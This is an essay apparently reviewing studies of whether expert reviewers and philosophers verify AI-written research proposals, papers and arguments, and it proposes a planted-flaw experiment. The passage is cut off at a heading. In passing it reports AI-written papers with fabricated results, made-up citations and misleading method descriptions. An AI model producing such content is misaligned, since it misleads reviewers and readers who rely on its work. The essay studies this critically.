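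Then 79 researchers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from. Every reviewer judged at least one human and one AI proposal. The last column of the table covers AI proposals that Si picked by hand rather than by the system's own ranking.

| Average score out of 10 | Human | AI | AI, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
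| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI proposals' lead on novelty held up in every statistical test the team ran, but the differences in feasibility could easily be due to chance. General leniency can't explain the lead, because the same reviewers judged both kinds of proposal.

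The match was still imperfect. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared the AI's top-ranked ideas with roughly typical ideas from experts. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which some reviewers may have taken as a sign of care.

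Making the style uniform meant that reviewers read even the human ideas in a language model's prose. The study can therefore show which ideas they preferred, but not whether AI prose impresses them. A study testing whether an AI's fluency sways philosophers would have to leave some texts in their original prose.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports the opposite result on novelty. It describes a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories, which found their research rigorous but less novel than human work.

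### Equal scores without evidence of checking

In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave human and AI writers the same title, background and goal for each of eight projects. Four senior researchers, who also co-wrote the study, scored the resulting one-page plans out of 5. The 8 human plans averaged 3.52 and the 24 AI plans averaged 3.51.

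The team had corrected the human writers' grammar and typos but left their style unchanged. The reviewers correctly identified 72% of the human plans and 79% of the AI plans, often because an AI plan looked "too clean" or had no citations. The reviewers were therefore only partly blind to authorship, and a penalty for suspected AI authorship could have cancelled out a real advantage in the AI plans. Two AI models gave the AI plans scores about a point higher than the human ones, which is a reason not to replace human reviewers with AI models in such a study.

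Equal scores also don't show that anyone checked the plans. Reviewers could produce averages like 3.52 and 3.51 by working through every step and finding the two kinds equally sound, or by giving about 3.5 to any tidy plan. The scores on the human plans don't show which happened, because nobody knew beforehand how good those plans were and none contained a planted flaw.

Using published papers as the human controls helps a little, because someone has already vetted them. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts scored 20 anonymous manuscripts about detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They rated the AI-written manuscripts about as highly as papers from established conferences. But the experiment included no paper that its designers knew to be bad, so we can't tell whether the experts would have marked one down.

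Side-by-side comparison has the same limitation. For *PaperOrchestra* (2026), eleven AI researchers compared AI-written papers with the human originals and preferred the human version's literature review 57% of the time. Having the same person judge both papers removes differences in strictness between reviewers, but that person can still prefer one when both are bad.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

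An experimenter can also check reviewers' scores without planting flaws, by having the proposals carried out and the results judged. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out proposals from the earlier study, 19 by humans and 24 by the AI system. The team randomly assigned the proposals within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal who had written them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on a project and could change experimental details but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers, also blind to the source, then judged the resulting short papers and code.

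| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up slightly lower, but with so few projects, that gap could be chance.

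Chance in which ideas were carried out may account for part of the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had an initial average effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The human ideas they carried out started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If those differences were noise in the first reviews, new reviewers would have given the two groups closer scores even without any experiments. This could explain 0.7 or 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the falls in effectiveness, but almost none of the difference for novelty.

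The fall in effectiveness means that the original reviewers' approval was poor evidence that an idea would work. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting afterwards than the others. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because they had to predict the results of experiments that nobody had run, and could guess wrong even after studying a proposal closely.

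Novelty is different, because running an experiment doesn't change whether somebody has already published the method. The AI ideas' novelty scores still fell by a full point, while the human ideas' scores hardly fell. The later reviewers may have recognised more earlier work, since they had a finished paper and spent about 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the proposals. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less original. To test these explanations, someone would have to search for earlier versions of the ideas.

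### Experts told to look for plagiarism

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with a cheaper version of Si's system. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for writing whole research papers.

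The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm each case. The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%). Including cases where the authors couldn't be reached, the total was 18 (36%). The confirmed cases included two of Si's four published examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

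The contrast with the high novelty scores suggests that experts find more when told to look for a particular fault. But in 80 of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, ordinary reviewers linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal wasn't new. The two studies also used mostly different documents and experts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. A cleaner test would give all reviewers the same proposals and tell only half of them to search for sources.

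The 24% can't show that AI systems copy more than people do, because nobody searched the human proposals in the same way. Researchers often reinvent or borrow methods without knowing it, so a determined search might find that many human proposals also overlap with earlier papers.

Gupta and Pruthi planted plagiarism only to test software. They had a language model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and found that automated detectors were inadequate at catching the copying. If they had mixed a few of these in with the proposals the experts reviewed, they could also have measured how much copying the experts missed.

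### Three papers at a 2025 workshop

The AI Scientist's makers also submitted its work to ordinary peer review. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report sending three papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, and published an account of the experiment in *Nature* the following March.

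The human submissions were a partial control because they went through the same review, but they were on different topics. People had also selected the AI papers, choosing three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, running each several times and submitting the best paper from each.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Even if each of the three AI papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about two thirds of the time. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the system's papers were as good as the average submission.

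The reviews are more informative than the scores because Yamada and colleagues examined the accepted paper themselves and found flaws that nobody had planted. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the network could have done well by memorizing answers. One figure showed one model clearly outperforming another, while the text claimed otherwise. The paper also described its main method misleadingly. The method penalized large changes in the network's representation of its input from one step to the next, but readers could easily think it penalized changes in the network's "hidden state", its running memory.

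At least one reviewer did think so, and summarised the method as penalising "large deviations between subsequent time steps of the hidden state". Neither the two published reviews nor the team's summary of all three mentions the overlapping data or the contradictory figure. A reviewer would have needed the code to discover the overlap, but could have noticed the contradiction by comparing the figure with the text. The reviewers made other sensible criticisms, such as the lack of a good reason to expect the method to work. Accepting the paper may also have been the right decision, since the team itself considered it a borderline accept for a workshop.

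Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that peer review is an unreliable way to judge AI-written papers, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. His team tried what it calls shadow evaluation. An AI system had six days and $3,000 of computing to answer the research question of an unpublished human-written paper, and that paper's authors then judged the result. In the two cases tried, they gave the AI's papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

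People who have just worked on the same question know where the difficulties are and have more reason to check than a tired referee. *智能的边界* (科技小蘑菇, 2026) reports that one such judge criticised the AI for drawing sweeping conclusions from a few failed tests. This specific criticism is better evidence of checking than the low score. But the judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Having them also judge a rival human paper on the same question would have shown how harsh they are in general.

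### A larger trial with access to the code

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, collected far more reviews. Their system wrote 166 papers on AI without human intervention, and 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. The reviewers knew that every paper was AI-written. They had access to the code, experiment logs and raw results, and were instructed to check the papers' claims against them.

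The average rating was 3.17 out of 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance, and nobody gave more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. In 44% of the reviews, the reviewer described at least one problem such as a made-up citation, a fabricated result or an unfair comparison.

These ratings are much lower than those of the accepted workshop paper, but Tang and colleagues released every paper instead of choosing the best. Their reviewers were also told to be suspicious, and they judged no human-written papers under the same conditions. The low average could therefore reflect bad papers, unusually close checking or a dislike of AI-written work.

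Reviewers formally reported an integrity problem in 43.5% of the reviews with a rating of 0, but in only one of the 50 reviews with a rating of 6. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that such problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. But the link could have other causes, as could the similar link among the *BMJ* reviewers, who reported more errors in papers they rejected. One paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers reported an integrity problem, so at least one reviewer who gave it a 6 missed the problem, disagreed that it was one or didn't record it.

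Reviewers were also less confident in their endorsements (scores of 6) than in their rejections (scores of 0), with confidence of 3.46 compared with 4.30 out of 5.

Telling reviewers to check doesn't guarantee that they will, and the trial can't show how many false claims they missed. The team could easily have planted errors by changing a number in some of the papers so that it no longer matched the logs, and then counted how many reviewers noticed.

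## Philosophers judging AI-written philosophy

Reviewers of an AI-written machine learning paper can compare its claims with the code and logs, but a philosopher reading an AI system's argument about free will has nothing similar to consult. None of the studies and publishing decisions below involved planted errors, but some are much better evidence than others of whether philosophers checked what they read.

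The earliest evidence concerns models that are now long out of date. Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writing and asked experts on Dennett to distinguish his real answers to philosophical questions from the model's imitations. The experts did better than chance but often chose an imitation. They could have identified the real answers by recognising Dennett's opinions and style, without considering whether the answers were right. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) later reported interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who did not find language models useful for critical thinking, partly because the models lacked memory and consistent beliefs. This criticism concerns the models as conversation partners, not the quality of a finished argument.

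### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to measure the quality of philosophical arguments without an answer key. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. They claim that arguments on such questions are easier to assess than conclusions, especially when an argument responds to a particular text. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but if Alice defends it only for worlds with finite well-being, both its supporters and its critics can see that an objection about infinite well-being doesn't apply to her version.

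Cooper and colleagues admit that this claim is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that both sides of an unsettled debate often acknowledge the same arguments as important. This is fairly weak support, because two people can agree that an argument matters and still disagree about whether it succeeds. Having experts score the same arguments independently and comparing their scores is more informative.

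The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated smaller numbers. The raters typically spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short text and its critique, and gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Scale | What it measures |
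|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the point under attack is to the text |
| Strength | How successfully the critique attacks that point |
| Correctness | How far the critique's own claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous the critique is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the text |
| Single issue | How far it keeps to one issue |
| Overall | The rater's general verdict |

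Separate scales for clarity and correctness let a rater record that a critique is perfectly clear but completely wrong. With a single quality grade, it would be harder to tell whether she had noticed the mistake or had just liked the writing.

### A plausible objection that fails

One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

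1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to two of the critiques, the conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't get an "ought" from an "is" because one of its premises already contains a hidden "ought". That premise is premise 1 in one critique and premise 2 in the other. The table shows three experts' scores.

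| | "Ought" in premise 1 | "Ought" in premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A person who thought nobody had moral obligations could accept it. But she could not then accept premise 2, because it implies that Bertie really has the obligation Dahlia believes he has. Premise 2 therefore makes a moral claim, even though it contains no moral words.

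Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 both for strength and overall. Its written reasoning included the fact that premise 1 describes a belief, which defeats the critique, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as if the premise asserted it. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. It was one of the model's largest errors in the dataset, so it is a poor guide to the model's average performance and a worse one to current models.

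These two critiques would make a good test of checking, although Cooper and colleagues didn't design them as one. They begin with almost the same words, reach the same verdict and are about equally clear. A philosopher who already believes that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" will welcome both. To see why only one succeeds, she has to work out what each premise asserts. If she endorses both, she is probably relying on the verdict or the prose. Rejecting both would be harder to interpret, since she might have a reason for counting premise 2 as purely factual, so an experimenter would need to ask why she rejected them.

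### How far the raters agreed

To measure agreement, Cooper and three others each scored the same 52 critiques, and two more people scored some of them. They did not see one another's first scores. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the argument, not because other people disagreed.

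The table shows how far the scores were from the average of everyone's final scores. The distance is a weighted average of the differences on the 0-to-1 scales, with half the weight on the overall verdict.

| Scores | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Human raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Human raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, first attempt | 0.123 |
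| Cooper, after rechecking but before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Rechecking brought Cooper's scores nearly as close to the final average as the raters' scores were after hours of discussion, though some of that closeness was inevitable because the average includes her own scores. She could also consult scores from AI models, but felt they helped much less than rechecking. An expert's first verdict can apparently leave a good deal unchecked, even when she knows her job is to grade the argument.

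The raters resolved most of their differences through discussion, so their final scores are not six independent verdicts. By Goldman's reasoning, a rater's change of mind adds evidence only if good points are more likely to persuade her than bad ones. The instructions encouraged this, but the scores don't show how well the raters followed them. Four of the six also co-wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more.

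Most of the large disagreements were about how to interpret a text or how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about the critique's strength, as one would expect if arguments are easier to assess than conclusions. That claim is less convincing for arguments that appeal to intuition, because raters who share the intuition find the argument stronger and also tend to accept its conclusion. One disagreement about such an argument was still large at the end.

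The raters also had trouble deciding how much credit to give a vague critique that pointed towards a good objection. AI-written texts sometimes contained a correct point followed by sentences that suggested a misunderstanding of it. An expert who knows the good objection can easily read it into such a text, and she may then endorse an argument she supplied herself without verifying what the text says.

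The dataset can't show whether the raters checked AI-written critiques as carefully as human ones. The team hid the source of each critique, except in some early ratings, but the raters could often guess it. AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the team were almost always strong. A rater who noticed this could have scored many critiques roughly correctly from their style alone.

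### Three years of blind ratings

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, compared an AI's answers to philosophical questions with those of human philosophers. The study began with 16 participants, nine of them students, and a few later dropped out. Every year from 2023 to 2025, the participants proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish AI answers from human ones. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered them all. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5.

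| Year | Model | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The human answers serve as a control. The same 11 people wrote them each year, but their average score still rose by 0.46. They may have improved at the task, or the raters may have become more generous. If generosity explains the whole increase and raised the AI's scores by the same amount, only about 1.04 points of the AI's 1.50-point rise came from better answers.

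The comparison was still rather unfair to the humans. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about the price of a lunch, so the professors had little reason to do their best work. Meng and colleagues mixed the answers and removed the names, but they don't describe any attempt to match the answers for length or style. They also report averages without margins of error, which matters with so few raters.

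In 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six of the raters' criteria. The lead was largest for coherence (4.7 compared with 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 compared with 3.6). For argumentative rigour, the criterion closest to verification, the scores were 4.4 and 3.9. But no answer contained an error known to the researchers, so the high scores for rigour don't show that anyone worked through the steps. Including a few answers with an invalid step would have shown whether raters gave them lower scores for rigour but the same scores for clarity.

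At least one interviewee, a graduate student, described testing an AI's argument. He had challenged its defence of free will with a reductio ad absurdum, which tries to show that a claim leads to an absurd result. He said the AI returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. This is a single anecdote, and he knew he was talking to an AI, but he was checking whether the argument could withstand an objection, which the blind ratings did not require anyone to do.

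Participants said in interviews that AI lacked originality and real philosophical understanding, even though they gave its anonymous answers higher marks. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026), which discusses a later version of the study, suggests that some participants changed their criteria once AI had met them. The researchers' more charitable explanation is that the study made participants think harder about which parts of philosophy are essentially human. The participants' views on understanding need not be inconsistent, because someone can think an answer is rigorous and still deny that whatever produced it understands anything. The originality scores are harder to reconcile with the interviews.

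Better-known philosophers are now judging AI-written essays in the AI Philosophy Competition, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Each essay had to be mainly the work of an AI, and entrants had to explain how they produced it. Unless the organisers add human-written essays, the competition will show which AI essays the judges preferred but not how those essays compare with philosophy written by people. Even if the judges agreed, that would not show that they had checked the winning essay.

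### Citations that nobody looked up

These questions also arise outside experiments, in work that journals have already published. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article against the Enhanced Games, a sporting competition that permits performance-enhancing drugs. Arandjelović (2026) argues in *Against moral panic and citation fiction* that several of the article's citations appear to be invented, and that it cites genuine sources for conclusions they don't support. Gibson (2026) reports in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* that Arandjelović sees clear signs of AI involvement. People can invent references too, so the question of whether anyone checked them applies with or without AI.

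An invented reference has most of the advantages of a planted error. Anyone can confirm that it is wrong, and no philosopher would defend it as a matter of style or a gap that a competent reader could fill. If Arandjelović is right, the reviewers and editors either didn't look up these references or did nothing about what they found. This would be better evidence of a failure to check than the acceptance of most hoax papers. But it covers only the references, and a reviewer who ignored them could still have read the ethical argument carefully.

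Arandjelović also thinks the article's reasoning relies on false dichotomies and circular appeals to unspecified norms. He therefore had a motive to look for further faults, as did the job applicants who were more likely to find a coding mistake when it produced a surprising result. A reader who liked the article's conclusion might never have checked the references. The case can't show how often reviewers catch this fault, because papers they rejected for it would not have appeared in the journal.

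Gibson quotes an editorial by Udo Schuklenk in *Bioethics*, the journal that published the critique. Schuklenk says his publisher's automated reference check would have eliminated the manuscript before peer review. Such a check could catch nonexistent sources, but someone would still have to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument. Reviewers who know about the software may also feel less need to check the references themselves.

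### An article written mostly by Claude

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* knew about the AI's role when it published an article written mostly by Claude in the summer of 2026. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis and directed the work. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. The journal article names him as its author and mentions Claude only in the acknowledgments.

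An editor can know that an AI wrote a paper without telling the referees. Referees who don't know might give the paper the trust they usually give a human colleague, while referees who do might read it with more suspicion, or with more goodwill because they find the experiment interesting. In either case, their approval would not show that they had checked the argument. Specific objections that led to changes in the reasoning would be much better evidence that they had.

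Goldstein's corrections show that he checked at least the passages where he found errors, but not how many errors he missed. An experimenter could use his earlier drafts to test referees. A draft with one of the errors left in would contain an error nobody planted, in a known place, and the clean copy would be the same draft with only that error corrected. Referees' verdicts on the two would tell us more about whether they check than their approval of the finished article would.

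The journal soon decided to ban AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). It explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few to credential researchers. This reason would apply even if Claude's argument were flawless, so the ban is not evidence that the referees made a mistake. The article's publication is also not evidence that they checked it.

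Eva, Hadsell and Huitt defend the opposite policy in *Publishing Robots*. They would let journals consider AI-written manuscripts if each has at least one human sponsor. They begin by imagining a referee who has just read a superbly written article that accurately summarises the literature and solves a problem. The example takes the article's accuracy as given, but a real referee would have to establish it, and superb prose would not help her. A sponsor who had worked through the argument could make her job easier, but one who had only found it impressive would add another endorsement from someone who had not checked it.

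### Whether human authorship is evidence

In the post excerpted by Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel argues that journals should reject AI-written submissions. He thinks that an expert having written a text is some evidence that its view is worth considering, even if an AI could have produced the same words. Experts choose words with a sensitivity that they may not be able to explain, whereas someone who only reads an AI's draft can accept a word that is only approximately right. On this view, Goldstein's approval of Claude's sentences is weaker evidence of their quality than if he had written them himself.

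Dale Miller replied that authorship matters much less once a paper has appeared in a journal such as *Ethics*, because publication there is such strong evidence that the paper is worth reading. Whether he is right depends on how well the journal's referees tell sound papers from unsound ones. The table uses invented figures, in which half of the human-written submissions and a tenth of the AI-written ones are sound, and assumes that referees judge both kinds equally well.

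| | Before review | After an approval that multiplies the odds by 4.5 | After an approval that multiplies them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 50% | 82% | 99% |
| AI-written | 10% | 33% | 92% |

With referees as good as those in the last column, a reader could almost ignore who wrote the paper. With the weaker referees, a published AI-written paper would still probably be unsound. Most approvals by medical and journal reviewers in earlier studies were probably much weaker evidence than even the approvals in the middle column. The commenter "Grumpy Logician" added that published papers vary greatly in quality and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than anyone else involved. Miller accepted this for authors he respects, but doubted it gave him much reason to prefer an unknown human to an AI.

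Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's word choice, but objected that journals have no public way to verify who chose the words. A rule requiring human authorship would depend on authors' promises and editors' suspicions. Detection software partly addresses this problem. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) used a detector called MELD to analyse papers from two journals and two preprint archives. He set its threshold using papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all older than ChatGPT, so that it would wrongly flag only 1% of human writing. If MELD also catches nearly all AI text, as it did in its developers' own tests, a flagged share of 12% implies a true share of about 11%.

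Noichl's estimate covers any text that has passed through an AI, including translations and edited drafts, so it doesn't show how much of the reasoning came from an AI. His threshold is too lenient for accusing individuals, since a journal that used it on 1,000 human-written submissions would wrongly flag about ten. Noichl mentions a commercial detector with a reported false positive rate of one in 10,000, which would make Alshanetsky's objection less serious. Still, detectors have trouble distinguishing a paper that an AI wrote from one that it only polished, and Schwitzgebel's argument depends on that distinction.

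Other readers were more concerned about their time. The philosopher Patrick Lin said that AI lets people produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them, so it is reasonable to skip AI-assisted posts. Reviewers are already under considerable pressure, and Weinberg reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. But readers who refuse all AI-assisted work would miss more if *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier 2026) is right that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research.

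One commenter said he used to assume that an author's difficult sentences would make sense if he worked at them, but he had no such confidence in text from Claude. His earlier assumption was a useful form of deference because it kept him reading until he understood. Without it, a reader might check an AI's argument more closely or might give up sooner. A study that recorded only whether philosophers endorsed the argument would not show which they had done.

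Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks that the origin of an idea matters for a different reason. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about the main questions for millennia and will never accumulate agreed truths, so he compares philosophy to literature, where the writer's voice and history matter. If he is right, an AI-written argument could pass every check and still lack much of what makes philosophy worth reading. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that philosophers do accumulate results about arguments, such as which objections a theory of mind faces and which versions of it fail. This is close to Cooper and colleagues' claim, and someone can check such results without settling which theory is true.

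Lin and Matthew Braham argued about how much of philosophy anyone can check. Braham pointed out that when a mathematician used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, other mathematicians started checking it. Lin answered that most philosophical questions have no verifiable answer. Braham agreed that some don't, but gave examples that philosophers can test, such as Kant's claim that his different formulations of the categorical imperative, his basic moral principle, are equivalent. A single action that one formulation permits and another forbids would refute that claim. Researchers could then show the action to a philosopher who had endorsed an AI's proof of the equivalence and ask which step of the proof failed.

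## How to test philosophers who endorse AI-produced positions

An experimenter could test whether philosophers check the AI-written arguments they endorse by giving them sound and flawed versions of the same arguments and comparing their verdicts. We know of no such experiment on philosophers. The closest is Meng and colleagues' blind comparison of AI and human answers, which included no planted flaws and didn't vary what the raters believed about who or what wrote the answers. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented unless the text names a source.

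### Eight versions of each argument

The experimenter makes eight versions of each short argument by an AI system by varying three features. The reasoning is sound or flawed, the prose is polished or plain, and the label names an AI or a philosopher as the author. Each philosopher reads eight different arguments, one in each version. Eight groups of philosophers rotate through the versions, so every argument appears in all of them.

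The plain prose should be clumsier than the polished prose but just as clear. A polished version might read, "Every moral conviction Ana holds depends, in the end, on one and the same assumption." The plain version could be, "There is one assumption. Ana has moral beliefs. All of them depend on it." If the plain version were also harder to follow, a philosopher could reject it because she didn't understand it, as may have happened with the sound but awkward student proof. Before the experiment, other readers should give each version separate ratings for clarity and elegance.

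The two labels should differ only in the author they name. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) discusses an experiment that broke this rule. It points out that one label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", while the other credited the writer Queneau, so readers could have been responding to his reputation. Further tests suggested that the bias against AI didn't depend on this wording, but an experimenter can avoid the doubt by writing "An AI system wrote this argument" and "A philosopher wrote this argument".

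The table gives invented figures for how often three imaginary groups of philosophers would endorse each version. The first group verifies the reasoning, the second judges by the prose, and the third judges by the authorship label, trusting human authors more than AI. The last column shows a mixed group in which half verify the reasoning, a quarter judge by the prose and a quarter judge by the label.

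| Version | Verification | Fluency | Deference | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, polished, "philosopher" | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Sound, polished, "AI" | 85% | 85% | 45% | 75% |
| Sound, plain, "philosopher" | 85% | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| Sound, plain, "AI" | 85% | 45% | 45% | 65% |
| Flawed, polished, "philosopher" | 15% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Flawed, polished, "AI" | 15% | 85% | 45% | 40% |
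| Flawed, plain, "philosopher" | 15% | 45% | 85% | 40% |
| Flawed, plain, "AI" | 15% | 45% | 45% | 30% |

Philosophers who trust AI more than their colleagues would show the reverse of the deference column.

The mixed group endorses 75% of sound versions and 40% of flawed ones on average, so its endorsement multiplies the odds that a version is sound by about 1.9. Polish and the human label each add 10 percentage points to its endorsement rate. But these averages could also come from a group in which everybody checks about half of what they read. The experimenter can look at each philosopher's eight verdicts for signs of which kind of group it is, though eight verdicts are weak evidence about any one person.

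A label may also change how carefully people check, as it seems to have done with Nahar and colleagues' lay readers. If philosophers behave the same way, they might endorse 85% of sound arguments under either label, but 15% of flawed arguments under the AI label and 50% under the human label.

The effect of labels on philosophers is hard to predict, because results for other readers conflict. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults. But in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people the same short stories labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author given, and found no reliable overall effect. Readers with more positive attitudes to AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written. A null result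 could therefore hide opposite effects on philosophers who favour AI and those who dislike it, so the experimenter should ask about their attitudes, preferably weeks before they read anything.

### An argument and its flawed twin

The table shows one possible item, reduced to its main steps. In the real text, a few hundred words of explanation and examples would separate these steps. The last column is a stand-in for the matched control, which a philosopher would have to write.

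| Step | AI argument, clean copy | AI argument, flawed twin | Human-authored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is one assumption on which all of Ana's moral beliefs depend. | Each of Ana's moral beliefs depends on some assumption or other. | There is one teacher on whose word all of Ben's moral beliefs rest. |
| 2 | A belief "depends on" an assumption if Ana would have to give up the belief on learning that the assumption was false. | Same as clean copy | A belief "rests on" a teacher's word if Ben would have to give up the belief on learning that the teacher was unreliable. |
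| 3 | So there is one assumption such that Ana would have to give up all her moral beliefs on learning that it was false. | Same as clean copy | So there is one teacher such that Ben would have to give up all his moral beliefs on learning that the teacher was unreliable. |

The flawed twin contains a quantifier shift from "each belief depends on some assumption" to "some assumption supports every belief". Suppose Ana's belief that eating pigs is wrong depends on the assumption that pigs feel pain, and her belief that lying is wrong depends on an assumption about trust. If she learned that pigs feel no pain, she could still believe that lying is wrong. In Ana's case, both premises of the flawed twin would be true and its conclusion false.

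Without the words "or other", "some assumption" could mean a single assumption that all the beliefs share, and a philosopher who read it that way would be right to accept the argument.

An equivocation would also work as a planted error. An author could say that every action has a reason, meaning a cause, and then argue that anyone who has a reason for an action, now meaning a consideration in its favour, is at least partly justified. The experimenter should test such items on philosophers rather than students. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot found that professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at using conceptual information, so an equivocation that fools most undergraduates might be too easy for philosophers to spot.

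An experimenter can test whether philosophers look up a source by misreporting what it found. For example, the clean copy of an argument about moral intuition could correctly report Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that expertise didn't protect philosophers from order effects, and the flawed copy could report that expertise did protect them. The experimenter would have to exclude philosophers who already know the study, since they could catch the error from memory.

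### Why a false premise is a poor test

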